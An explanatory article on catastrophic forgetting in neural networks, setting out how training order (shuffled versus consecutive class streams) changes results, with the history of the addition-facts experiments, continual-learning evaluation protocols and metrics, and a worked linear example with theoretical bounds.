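# Catastrophic forgetting under shuffled and consecutive class streams

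## What catastrophic forgetting is and why training order matters

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is a large, rapid loss of performance on earlier material when an artificial neural network trains on later material. A network that recognises handwritten zeros almost perfectly may recognise hardly any after a short spell of training on ones alone. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a network that loses one body of material while training on another can learn both if the same examples alternate. So lack of room in the network does not explain the loss, which depends on the order of the examples.

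Catastrophic forgetting makes it expensive to keep a network up to date. New data keep arriving after the network has gone into service, and training it on those data alone would be cheap but would erase too much of what it has learned. According to van de Ven and colleagues, practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new. Storage limits or privacy rules can make even that impossible by putting the old data out of reach. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) gives this difficulty as one motive for continual learning, the field that looks for ways to let a network accumulate knowledge from data that change over time.

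### How a network learns, and why researchers shuffle the data

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. Usually, the experimenter feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The algorithm that computes this direction for all the weights at once is called backpropagation. Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses, are often trained with other rules, but they also store what they learn in their weights. Both kinds of network use the same weights for many examples, so a change made for one example can alter the response to another.

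A class is a category that the network has to tell apart from others. MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digit images, has ten classes, one per digit. The stream is the sequence of training examples in the order the network receives them. A task is a segment of the stream that the experimenter treats as one unit. De Lange and colleagues define it as an isolated training phase with a new batch of data, which may bring new classes, a new domain or a new kind of output. Split MNIST, a common benchmark, divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In papers on spiking networks, a task is often a single digit.

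Suppose there are K equally common classes, and write Lₖ(w) for the average error on class k when the weights are w. The aim of ordinary training is to make the average over all the classes small:

L(w) = (1/K) · [L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + L_K(w)]

Each training step uses only one example or a small batch. It moves the weights from w to w − η·g, where g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on that example rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, a small number. If the example comes at random from the whole collection, g is on average the gradient of L. A step on an image of a seven may favour sevens, but the next few images are probably other digits and move the weights in other directions. Over many steps, the weights roughly follow the average update over all ten classes.

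When every example comes from class 7, the average of g is the gradient of L₇ alone, so the other nine classes have no influence on the step. If a change that helps with sevens also ruins the response to zeros, there are no examples of zeros to correct it.

This is why researchers shuffle their training data. Shuffled examples are close to independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each comes from the same distribution, regardless of what came before it. They are not quite iid, because each image appears once before any repeats, but the difference is slight for present purposes. De Lange and colleagues note that work on neural networks has mostly used fixed problems with shuffled data, and has gained a great deal from going over the same data many times. Both practices assume that all the data are available from the start.

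Researchers did not always expect training without shuffling to cause so much forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors supposed that the many small weight changes made for new material might largely cancel one another out in their effect on the old, so that forgetting would be mild.

### The addition-facts experiment

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed otherwise in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989). "Connectionist" was then the usual word for models of the mind built from neural networks, and they wanted to know whether such models could account for human learning. They trained a network on simple arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who rebuilt the network in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), describe 28 input units, 50 units in a hidden layer between input and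 output, and 24 output units. Twelve inputs coded each of the two numbers and four coded the operation. Three neighbouring units, switched on together, stood for a digit, so the codes for 1 and 2 shared two of their three units.

McCloskey and Cohen trained this network in two ways. In what they called concurrent training, they drew problems at random from the complete set, and the network learned all the sums. In sequential training, they trained it on the "ones facts" (1+1, 1+2, 5+1 and so on) until it made no errors, then switched to the "twos facts" without returning to the ones. They chose this order because it seemed closer to what children encounter at school.

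The network learned the twos but forgot the ones almost at once. Accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that it dropped to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos and to 1% after five more, with no correct answers by the fifteenth. French lists 17 problems in each set, with 1+2 and 2+1 in both, whereas Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, describes a twos set without them. The main result does not depend on this overlap. Hetherington and Seidenberg used two sets of 16 problems with none in common and found that, averaged over five runs of the simulation, the number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five.

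McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment allowed a closer comparison with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had asked subjects to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the same kind of material, with an extra input to mark which list was meant. The network learned every pair when it was trained on both lists concurrently. When it was trained on one list and then the other, it retained almost nothing of the first list after an amount of new learning that left human subjects with about half. When tested on the old pairs, it tended to produce something close to the new adjective.

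McCloskey and Cohen then tried to reduce the interference by varying the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training the network on the first list well past mastery, freezing some of the weights, and changing the target values for the output units. None of this brought the interference down to an acceptable level. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in models of recognition memory. As the models learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated, rather than improving as expected.

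### How much was lost, and how much the order was to blame

A network that gives no correct answers may still retain some of what it learned. To test this, Hetherington and Seidenberg waited until their network had lost the ones, then retrained it on a mixture of ones and never-seen threes. If nothing remained of the ones, both sets should have taken equally long to learn. The network relearned the ones faster, with accuracy on them rising from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Psychologists call this advantage "savings". It qualifies the addition-facts result, but it doesn't hold everywhere, since according to French, later work found cases of deeper forgetting.

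Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that fully concurrent training was unrealistic, but they thought McCloskey and Cohen's alternative was equally unrealistic, since no arithmetic primer drills the ones and then drops them for good. They therefore trained a network in five overlapping stages, gradually introducing the twos, threes, fours and fives while phasing out older problems. The ones disappeared entirely after the fourth stage. After thirty-five more passes, which included 2,730 trials on other problems, the network still got 91% of the ones right.

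That number is striking because the same network lost nearly everything in ten passes when trained in the strict order, and Murre checked whether the result would hold for other material. He trained a small network to reproduce ten random patterns in four different orders. Learning the patterns strictly one at a time left the network worse at recall than before any training. Learning them in two blocks of five did less harm, but still a considerable amount. He also tried a moving window, which kept the most recent patterns in training and resembled the overlapping stages, but even the widest window did hardly better than the two blocks. Training each new pattern alongside three or four earlier ones, picked at random from everything learned so far, worked. This took no more repetitions in total than the window, so the gain came from which old patterns returned, and when. Making the hidden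 layer larger hardly mattered, in his simulations or in Hetherington and Seidenberg's.

These networks are tiny, and Hetherington and Seidenberg warned against drawing general principles from toy problems, including their own. Still, by 1992 the two papers had established that "sequential" training covers a range of orders, and that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on which one the experimenter picks.

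### Stability and plasticity

Any system that learns over time has to keep what it knows (stability) and take in what is new (plasticity). The conflict between the two is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. If all of a network's weights are frozen, it forgets nothing but also learns nothing. If they are all free to follow the latest examples, it learns quickly but loses what it learned before. French treats catastrophic forgetting as a radical case of this dilemma, which faces every model of memory. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that methods that reduce forgetting often make the network slower or worse at learning new things.

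The conflict between retaining old classes and learning new ones is barely visible in a shuffled stream. All classes arrive together, so none is older than the others, and one cannot tell from a good final score how the network would divide its weights between old and new classes if it had to. The conflict is strongest when the stream finishes each class before starting the next.

People mostly manage the compromise well, but animals may not always do so, and training order seems to matter for them too. French describes experiments in which rats learned how long after the start of a trial food would become available. Rats that learned a 40-second delay and then an 8-second delay relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if nothing of the original learning remained. Other rats learned both delays concurrently. After a period with only the 40-second delay, they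 could switch rapidly to 8 seconds and back again. French suggests, as one reasonable interpretation, that concurrent training had produced a different internal representation, and he remarks that a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost the same way. However, speed of relearning is an indirect measure of what an animal remembers.

### One contrast, many names

The contrast that McCloskey and Cohen drew has since appeared in several fields, under a new name in almost every one. McClelland, O'Reilly and McNaughton (1995), writing about the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex, described how the brain "interleaves" new memories with others so that the neocortex can absorb them slowly. In work on spiking networks, Panda, Allred and colleagues (*ASP*, 2017) compared digits presented "intermixed" with digits presented one class after another, and called the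 latter a dynamic environment.

| All classes mixed | One class or group after another | Where the words occur |
|---|---|---|
| concurrent | sequential | Connectionist psychology: McCloskey and Cohen, Hetherington and Seidenberg, French |
| interleaved | blocked | Research on memory and practice; McClelland and colleagues for interleaving |
| interleaved | sequential | Continual learning: van de Ven and colleagues |
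| iid | class-ordered | Deep learning; De Lange and colleagues for iid |
| intermixed | dynamic | Spiking networks: Panda and colleagues |
| non-dynamic | dynamic | Other papers on spiking networks |
| **shuffled** | **consecutive** | The terms from here on |

The older terms don't mean exactly the same thing. Blocks can repeat, as they do in most studies of practice, but no task returns in the consecutive protocol. "Dynamic" could also describe a world that drifts gradually, and every stream is sequential because its examples come one after another. "Shuffled" and "consecutive" describe only the order.

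Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the shuffled condition. In most of machine learning, shuffling is the standard way to train a network. Van de Ven and colleagues use it as a control, to show that the network has the capacity to learn all the classes. Panda and colleagues regard it as a remedy already applied, because a mixed stream keeps presenting old classes along with new ones. They doubt that a device learning in real time could store the old data this requires. A high score under shuffling can therefore be read as normal learning or as a sign that the experimenter removed the difficulty beforehand.

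Two methods may score within a point of each other when the digits are shuffled but far apart when they arrive one class after another, even though the images and labels are identical. What does a method's score measure under each order?

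## How the two protocols are run and scored

To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to train the same network twice on the same examples, changing only their order. Putra and Shafique (2021) define the two conditions in *SpikeDyn*, a paper on energy-saving spiking networks that learn from unlabelled images. In a non-dynamic environment, the network receives samples from all tasks in random order, where each task is a single digit. In a dynamic environment, it receives the tasks one after another, with the same number of samples for each and no task repeated. They say the dynamic environment simulates an extreme condition.

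### Both protocols on MNIST

The shuffled protocol could run as follows:

1. Take 5,000 training images of each digit. (MNIST has between 5,421 and 6,742 per digit.)
2. Put the 50,000 images in random order.
3. Give the network random starting weights, feed it the images in that order, and update the weights along the way.
4. After every 5,000 images, pause the training and measure accuracy on test images of all ten digits.

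The consecutive protocol uses the same material:

1. Take the same 50,000 images and the same starting weights.
2. Sort the images by digit, but keep the order random within each digit.
3. Feed in the 5,000 zeros, then pause and test.
4. Feed in the 5,000 ones without showing any more zeros, then test on zeros and ones separately.
5. Continue up to the nines, testing after each digit on every digit so far.

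For the shuffled stream, Putra and Shafique plot accuracy against the number of training samples presented. For the consecutive stream, they report accuracy on the newest digit and accuracy on the earlier ones.

The equal numbers in the first step help make the test of the learning rule fair. Putra and Shafique object that Panda and colleagues, in earlier work on spiking networks, showed the network more samples of early digits than of late ones. The extra practice could help the network remember the early digits, and a reader could then wrongly credit the learning rule.

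A fair comparison also needs the same number of passes through the data, the same model and the same test set. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) met these conditions with Split MNIST. The consecutive run trained on each of the five tasks for 2,000 steps, with 128 images per step. The mixed run had the same total of 10,000 steps, but drew every batch from all ten digits. The network saw each image about 21 times in either run. Over 20 repetitions, its accuracy averaged 98.17% when the digits were mixed and 19.89% when they were consecutive. A network that recognised only the last two digits, and did so perfectly, would score about 20%.

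Unlike the shuffled protocol, the consecutive protocol requires choosing a class order, and ten digits can be arranged in over three million orders. The result of a single consecutive run may therefore depend on the order chosen. *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, a 2026 comparison of continual-learning methods, addresses this by testing every method on the same 11 task orders, one standard and ten random. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, ran all 24 orders of four traffic-forecasting tasks. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two of their scores, and nearly all of that came from which task was first.

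### Choices that are easy to confuse with order

Papers that describe their training as "sequential" can still differ in several other ways, including the number of passes over the data. Many experiments with consecutive tasks go over each task repeatedly before moving on, whereas others allow a single pass. In *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019) argue that even in a single pass, a network may make several weight updates on a batch before moving on, as long as the batch doesn't come back.

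The number of classes per task also varies. Each Split MNIST task has two digits for the network to tell apart. When a task has only one digit, every example has the same label, so a network trained with labels can get them all right by always giving that label, regardless of the image.

Some methods may store old examples and train on them again, which is called replay or rehearsal. New classes still arrive consecutively, but the network also trains on earlier ones. Papers don't always count this storage the same way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, point out that some methods store raw images and others store abstract features. Many well-known methods did markedly worse when the researchers imposed a common memory budget and, in other tests, a strict single pass.

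The choice with perhaps the largest effect is whether the network is told, at test time, which task an image belongs to. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three scenarios on this basis. In task-incremental learning, the network is told the task. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told but doesn't need to know, because the possible answers are the same in every task. In class-incremental learning, it has to work out both the task and the answer. The table shows what a network must do in each scenario after training on Split MNIST, with the scores that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias obtained from a plain network.

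| Scenario | Question about a test image | Consecutive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the pair, is it the first or the second digit? | 84.32% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? | 60.13% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.89% | 98.17% |

The score in the "consecutive" column falls from 84% to 20%, even though the training order is the same in every row. (Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows and 10% in the third.) The scenario also changes how methods compare. In the task-incremental scenario, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 99.06%, and replay with 100 stored images per digit scored 98.98%. In the class-incremental scenario, EWC scored 20.64% and replay 88.79%. So a test on a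 consecutive stream can still miss a 68-point difference between two methods.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) remark in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that when each task is a single digit, giving the network the task label gives it the answer. The class-incremental question is then the only one of the three that still tests recognition.

### Tuning on the whole sequence

Before training, the experimenter chooses settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Experimenters usually try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on a separate validation set. In the shuffled protocol, this reveals little about later data, because every stretch of the stream has roughly the same mix of digits as the validation set.

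In the consecutive protocol, the same procedure means training through to the nines with each candidate value, comparing the final scores, and then starting again from the zeros with the best value. A device that received the digits one after another could not do this. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay methods, calls it "aberrant" to set a parameter at the start using later results, and would base the choice only on present and past tasks. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) adds that repeated sweeps through the sequence also break the single-pass rule, so the published results may be better than can be achieved in practice.

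In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) tested how well methods perform when their settings are tuned on one sequence of classes and then used on another. They note that many earlier studies had tuned settings directly on the test data. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on one sequence, averaging over five class orders, and then applied the best combination to a sequence built from a different dataset. Both sequences had the same number of tasks and of classes per task. In one pairing, each sequence had 100 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection, with no class in common. After more than 8,000 experiments, they concluded that most leading methods did not reach their reported performance on the new sequence, and that the most recent methods tended to fall short by the most.

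A remedy that needs less compute is to tune on the first task alone. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compared several realistic ways of choosing settings and found that this did about as well as the others on common benchmarks. It also works when settings must be chosen before the later classes arrive, though the result may partly reflect how similar the tasks in those benchmarks are.

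An experimenter running both orders can use the same settings for both or tune separately for each. Using the same settings shows how order affects one configuration, which may happen to suit one of the streams. Tuning separately shows how well the method can do on each order, but then the learning rate may differ as well as the order. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter reports which one they made.

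### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed recording a consecutive run as a matrix. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on test examples of task j after training on task i has finished. Here is an invented run with three tasks, leaving out the tests on tasks that the network has not yet met:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
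|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.98 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | |
| Task 3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Each column is the history of one task. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.60, then to 0.20. The diagonal shows how well the network did on each task just after learning it, and the bottom row shows what it can do at the end. With T tasks, the final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

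A = (1/T) · [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] = (0.20 + 0.55 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.57

The forgetting score, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its best accuracy at any earlier stage, and averages the drops:

F = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [best earlier R(i, j) − R(T, j)], over tasks j = 1 to T − 1

= [(0.98 − 0.20) + (0.97 − 0.55)] / 2 = 0.60

Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the task's own training:

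B = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], over tasks j = 1 to T − 1

= [(0.20 − 0.98) + (0.55 − 0.97)] / 2 = −0.60

Forgetting and backward transfer are equal in size and opposite in sign here only because accuracy on each task peaked just after its own training. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example where they differ. Accuracy on a first task is 0.7 after its own training, rises to 0.8 after the second task, and then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. Its forgetting is 0.3, but its backward transfer is −0.2 because that score is measured from the initial 0.7 rather than the peak of 0.8.

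Definitions also vary slightly between papers. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) includes the final test when finding the best accuracy, so its forgetting score cannot drop below zero. In the version by Chaudhry and colleagues, the score can be negative, which means that later training improved an old task. "Average accuracy" is ambiguous too. Cha and Cho report both the final accuracy and the mean of the accuracies after every stage, each taken over the tasks so far. In the example, the stages give 0.98, 0.785 and 0.57, so the same run scores 0.57 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second.

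A shuffled run has no such matrix, because no task finishes. Sevens, for example, keep arriving throughout the run, so even if one tested all ten digits at ten points and filled in a table, there would be no accuracy "just after" the sevens to compare with a later one. A shuffled run does give a learning curve and a final accuracy for each digit. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato list a backward transfer of zero for a network trained on shuffled data, but that zero is not evidence that the network resists forgetting.

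### Why new and old tasks need separate scores

Freezing the network's weights after task 1 would give a bottom row of 0.98, 0, 0 and a forgetting score of zero, the best score possible without improvement on earlier tasks. The final average of 0.33 would indicate a problem, but not whether the network had failed to learn later tasks or had forgotten earlier ones, because a network that remembered only task 3 would have nearly the same average.

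For this reason, Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with a score called intransigence. It is a reference model's accuracy on the newest task minus the tested network's accuracy on the same task. The reference model is trained on all the data so far. If it reached 0.98 on task 3, the network in the worked matrix would have an intransigence of 0.02. This would mean that the network learned the new task almost as well as it could have and did poorly only on the old ones.

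Backward transfer has a related weakness, which Li, Lin and colleagues found in their traffic experiments. If a network learns a task badly, its performance on that task has little room to fall, and later training may even improve it. A poor start on the first task therefore made a method's backward transfer look good. On one of their error measures, the method with the best backward transfer did not have the lowest final error. They recommend reporting backward transfer together with the error on the current task and the final error.

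### Scores relative to an offline baseline

An accuracy of 0.57 would be poor on MNIST but respectable on a hard set of photographs. To compare datasets, researchers divide by the accuracy of an offline baseline, a model of the same kind that has trained in the ordinary way with repeated access to all the data. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, built three scores on this idea. In their class-by-class experiment, the network first learned half the classes together, the "base set", and then the rest one at a time. With T training sessions in all, and sums running from session 2 to session T:

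Ω_base = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (accuracy on the base set after session i / offline accuracy)

Ω_new = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (accuracy on session i's own material just after learning it)

Ω_all = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (accuracy on everything so far after session i / offline accuracy)

The offline accuracy is a single number measured on the base set. If it were 0.98, the worked matrix would give an Ω_base of 0.41, an Ω_new of 0.965 and an Ω_all of 0.69. These scores average over the whole run, so a network that forgets late scores higher than one that forgets early, even if both end in the same state.

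Kemker and colleagues compared a plain network with several methods for reducing forgetting. On MNIST, where the base set was five digits, the results were:

| Method | Ω_base | Ω_new | Ω_all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.181 |
| EWC | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| FEL (few units active at once) | 0.451 | 1.000 | 0.439 |
| GeppNet (replays stored data) | 0.960 | 0.824 | 0.922 |
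| GeppNet+STM (adds a short-term memory) | 0.919 | 0.599 | 0.824 |

The plain network classified every new digit correctly but forgot almost all of the base set. Its perfect Ω_new is weak evidence of learning, since a network that labelled every image "seven" would also score 1.000 on the sevens. GeppNet stayed accurate on the base set but was somewhat less accurate on new digits. It also stored all the training data and took up 190 megabytes, compared with about 2 for the plain network. Kemker and colleagues left PathNet out of this experiment because it must be told which session a test image comes from.

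Their other experiments also used consecutive sessions, but with different material, and a method's success on one consecutive stream was a poor guide to its success on another. When a network learned to classify birds and then sounds, or the reverse, EWC did best, with an average Ω_all of 0.913 against 0.275 for GeppNet. In the class-by-class experiment, averaged over three datasets, EWC scored 0.087 and GeppNet 0.818.

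Hayes, Cahill and Kanan (2018), in *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning*, adapted the ratio for networks that learn one example at a time in a single pass. They divide the accuracy at each test by the offline model's accuracy at that same point, and average over all the tests:

Ω = (1/T) · Σ (accuracy at test t / offline accuracy at test t)

T is now the number of tests. The same limits apply to four stream orders, including a shuffled one and one sorted by class, so the ratio can be compared across orders as well as datasets. But the offline model makes many passes over the data, so a ratio of 0.8 on a class-sorted stream could come from the order, the single pass, or both.

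### What the second run adds

A shuffled run under the same limits separates these causes. Aljundi and colleagues include three reference points: a plain network trained on consecutive tasks, the same samples shuffled but still seen in a single pass, and shuffled samples with five passes. Suppose these score 0.57, 0.93 and 0.98. Then the order lowers the score by 0.36, and the restriction to a single pass lowers it by another 0.05. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would attribute the whole 0.41 difference to the order.

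Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report measurements for a plain network on 20 tasks. Each task contained all ten digits, rotated by a fixed angle, so the consecutive stream grouped digits by angle rather than by class. In the consecutive runs, the network made one, two or five passes through each task before moving to the next.

| Passes | Shuffled | Consecutive | Gap | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
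| 1 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.40 |

More training improved the network's performance when the data were shuffled and worsened it when they were consecutive, so the performance gap between the two protocols depends on how long the network trains.

The gap also reflects how well the network learned each task, not just how much it forgot. With one pass, the consecutive order lowered accuracy by 0.30, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only 0.08 on average. The final accuracy and backward transfer imply that the network averaged about 0.61 on each task just after learning it, well below the shuffled run's 0.83. Most of the loss at one pass therefore came from tasks that the network never learned well. With five passes, it averaged about 0.81 just after learning, and nearly all the loss was forgetting. Tuning may have contributed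 to this. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose a learning rate of 0.003 for this network, from a range of 0.001 to 1, based on its results, and a low rate limits both learning and forgetting.

Each method needs its own shuffled and consecutive runs, because the plain network's shuffled score is not an upper limit for other methods. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's proposed method, which stores old examples, scored 0.86 on the consecutive stream after one pass, while the plain network scored 0.83 on shuffled data. A small gap between a method's two scores is not enough to recommend it. A method that scores 0.65 shuffled and 0.60 consecutive has a smaller gap than one that scores 0.95 and 0.80, but it is worse on both streams.

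## Why the same examples in a different order leave a different network

Each training step damages the network's performance on other examples, and later steps keep correcting that damage only when the stream is shuffled rather than consecutive. A model with three weights is enough to show this numerically.

### Two inputs that share a feature

The model multiplies each of three input values by a weight and adds up the results. It has to learn two examples: A = (1, 0, 2) with target +1, and B = (0, 1, 2) with target −1. The first weight affects only the output for A, the second affects only the output for B, and the third affects both. The model can fit both examples at once with weights of (1, −1, 0).

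Under squared error, the gradient points along the input, and the training rule is

w ← w + (error / 5) · x

where the error is the target minus the output. Both inputs have a squared length of 5, and dividing by it makes the step exactly large enough to fit the current example. This is the Kaczmarz method, a procedure from 1937 for solving linear equations. It is also the one-example case of the learner that Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyse in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Starting from zero, training goes as follows:

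| Step | Weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Train on A | (0.20, 0, 0.40) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Train on B | (0.20, −0.36, −0.32) | −0.44 | −1 |
| Train on A | (0.49, −0.36, 0.26) | 1 | 0.15 |
| Train on B | (0.49, −0.59, −0.20) | 0.08 | −1 |

The first step fits A perfectly, so further copies of A change nothing. But the step also raises the shared third weight, which moves B's output to 0.80, away from its target. B's error is now −1.8. Correcting it lowers A's output by 1.44, to −0.44, which has the wrong sign. Further copies of B change nothing either, so a block of 5,000 As followed by 5,000 Bs ends where one A and one B end. With smaller steps, the model would approach the same point more slowly.

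Alternating A and B gradually repairs the damage. A's error at the end of each cycle is 0.64 times what it was a cycle earlier, falling from 1.44 to 0.92 to 0.59, and after ten cycles it is below 0.03. The third weight swings between positive and negative as it settles towards zero, so the outputs come to depend only on the two private weights. A random shuffle reaches the same result at about half the speed, because roughly every second step repeats the previous input and has no error to correct.

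The overlap between the inputs sets both numbers. A step that corrects an error e on input x changes the output for another input z by

e · (x · z) / (x · x)

where x · z is the sum of the products of matching values. For A and B this ratio is c = 4/5 = 0.8. After one block of each, A's error is c(1 + c) = 1.44, and each further cycle multiplies it by c² = 0.64. With an overlap of 0.5 the two numbers would be 0.75 and 0.25. With no overlap, training on B would leave A alone, and order would not matter.

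The harm from an overlap also depends on the targets. If B's target were +1 as well, training on A would already bring B's output most of the way to its target, and the later step on B would give A an error of only c(1 − c) = 0.16. That error is largest, at 0.25, when the overlap is 0.5. Evron and colleagues find a similar pattern for pairs of whole tasks, measuring overlap by the angles between the tasks' inputs. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass, but small angles cause the most after many cycles, because each return to a task corrects so little. In their two-task formula, the distance from a joint solution can shrink as slowly as the squared cosine of the angle, which is 0.64 for A and B.

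In a deep network, interference depends on the gradients of the two outputs instead of the raw inputs. Two images interfere when training on them changes the same weights, and the amount of interference changes as the network's internal features change. In spiking networks, the corresponding measure is the overlap between the patterns that different units have learned. Replay works by putting the missing corrections back into the stream.

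### How a run of one class takes over the output

A classifier usually has one output unit per class. Each unit computes a score from the features h in the layer below, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

score of class k: zₖ = vₖ · h + bₖ

probability of class k: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here vₖ holds the unit's weights, and bₖ is its bias, a constant that it adds whatever the image. The usual training loss is −log p for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the target, and the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the biases by

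bₖ ← bₖ + η · (target − pₖ)

and changes the weights vₖ by the same amount times h. The score of the correct class goes up. The score of every other class goes down, including classes that have no examples in the current task.

Suppose a network starts with a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten digits. With a learning rate of η, an image of a seven raises the bias for "seven" by 0.9η and lowers each of the other nine by 0.1η. In a shuffled stream, ten images contain on average one of each digit, so each bias rises once by 0.9η and falls nine times by 0.1η, and these changes cancel. In a run of sevens, every image raises the bias for "seven" and lowers the others. If only the biases were learning, with η = 0.1, then 100 sevens in a row would raise the probability of "seven" from 10% to about 88% for any image, and 1,000 would raise it to about 99%.

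Every image shares the bias, so it behaves like the third value in the two-input example. The weights add to the effect when different digits produce overlapping features. Many networks use features that are never negative, so a change that raises the score for "seven" on sevens tends to raise it on zeros too.

The network should end up answering every input with the latest class. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) report figures that fit this closely in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*. With one class per task and a single pass through the data, a plain network scored 10.1% on MNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 1.0% on CIFAR-100 (the same with a hundred classes). Nines make up 1,009 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, so answering "nine" every time would also score 10.1%.

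This helps explain why the plain network did much better on Split MNIST when it was told which pair of digits to choose from. The network last trained on both digits in a pair at the same time, so neither had the advantage of being more recent. When it had to choose among all ten digits, the two it trained on last had that advantage over the other eight.

One possible remedy is to compute the softmax only over the classes in the current task, so that training does not directly lower the scores of absent classes. The network can still learn from a task with two digits, but with one digit the softmax gives a single probability that always equals 1, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Consecutive single classes are therefore a harder test for a softmax classifier than consecutive pairs, even apart from the difference in the number of tasks.

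### When tasks come back in a cycle or at random

The model in the two-input example recovered because A kept coming back. Evron and colleagues asked how far this holds for a linear model with any number of regression tasks. Their model has more weights than any single task can determine, and it trains on each task until the error is zero before starting the next. They assume that one set of weights, of limited size, solves all the tasks. They measure forgetting as the average squared error of the current weights on the tasks so far, rather than as a drop in accuracy.

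Under these assumptions, fitting a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, and this never takes them further from the joint solution. In the two-input example, the squared distance from (1, −1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.8 after the first step on A, and then to 1.15 after the step on B. The step on B ruined the output for A, but it still brought the weights closer to a solution for both. The consecutive stream doesn't include enough further steps that reduce this distance.

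The main worst-case results below omit constant factors. T is the number of different tasks, and k is the number of training rounds, with one task per round.

| Order of tasks | Forgetting in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Each task once, in the least favourable order | Approaches the maximum as tasks are added |
| The same cycle again and again | Between T²/k and T³/k |
| A random task each round, with repeats | 1/k |
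| Each task once, in random order | At most 1/T^(1/4) |

Evron and colleagues built a worst case for the consecutive protocol, a sequence in which neighbouring tasks are so similar that fitting each one hardly moves the weights towards the solution shared by all of them. Most of the tasks cluster near the first one, almost at right angles to the last, and by the end the model has forgotten nearly all of them. A shared solution therefore doesn't prevent forgetting when earlier tasks are never revisited.

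Forgetting in a repeating cycle fades to zero. Evron and colleagues proved an upper bound of T²/√k on it, and Kong and colleagues later proved the T³/k bound in the table.

For random order with repeats, the bound has improved quickly. In 2022 it grew with the number of weights, which made it nearly useless for large models. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues removed that dependence, but with a slower rate, 1/k^(1/4). They did this by showing that fitting a whole task amounts to one step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, on a modified error. According to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), a penalty on weight changes that grows stronger during training improves the rate to 1/k, and no continual-learning method can do better in the worst case.

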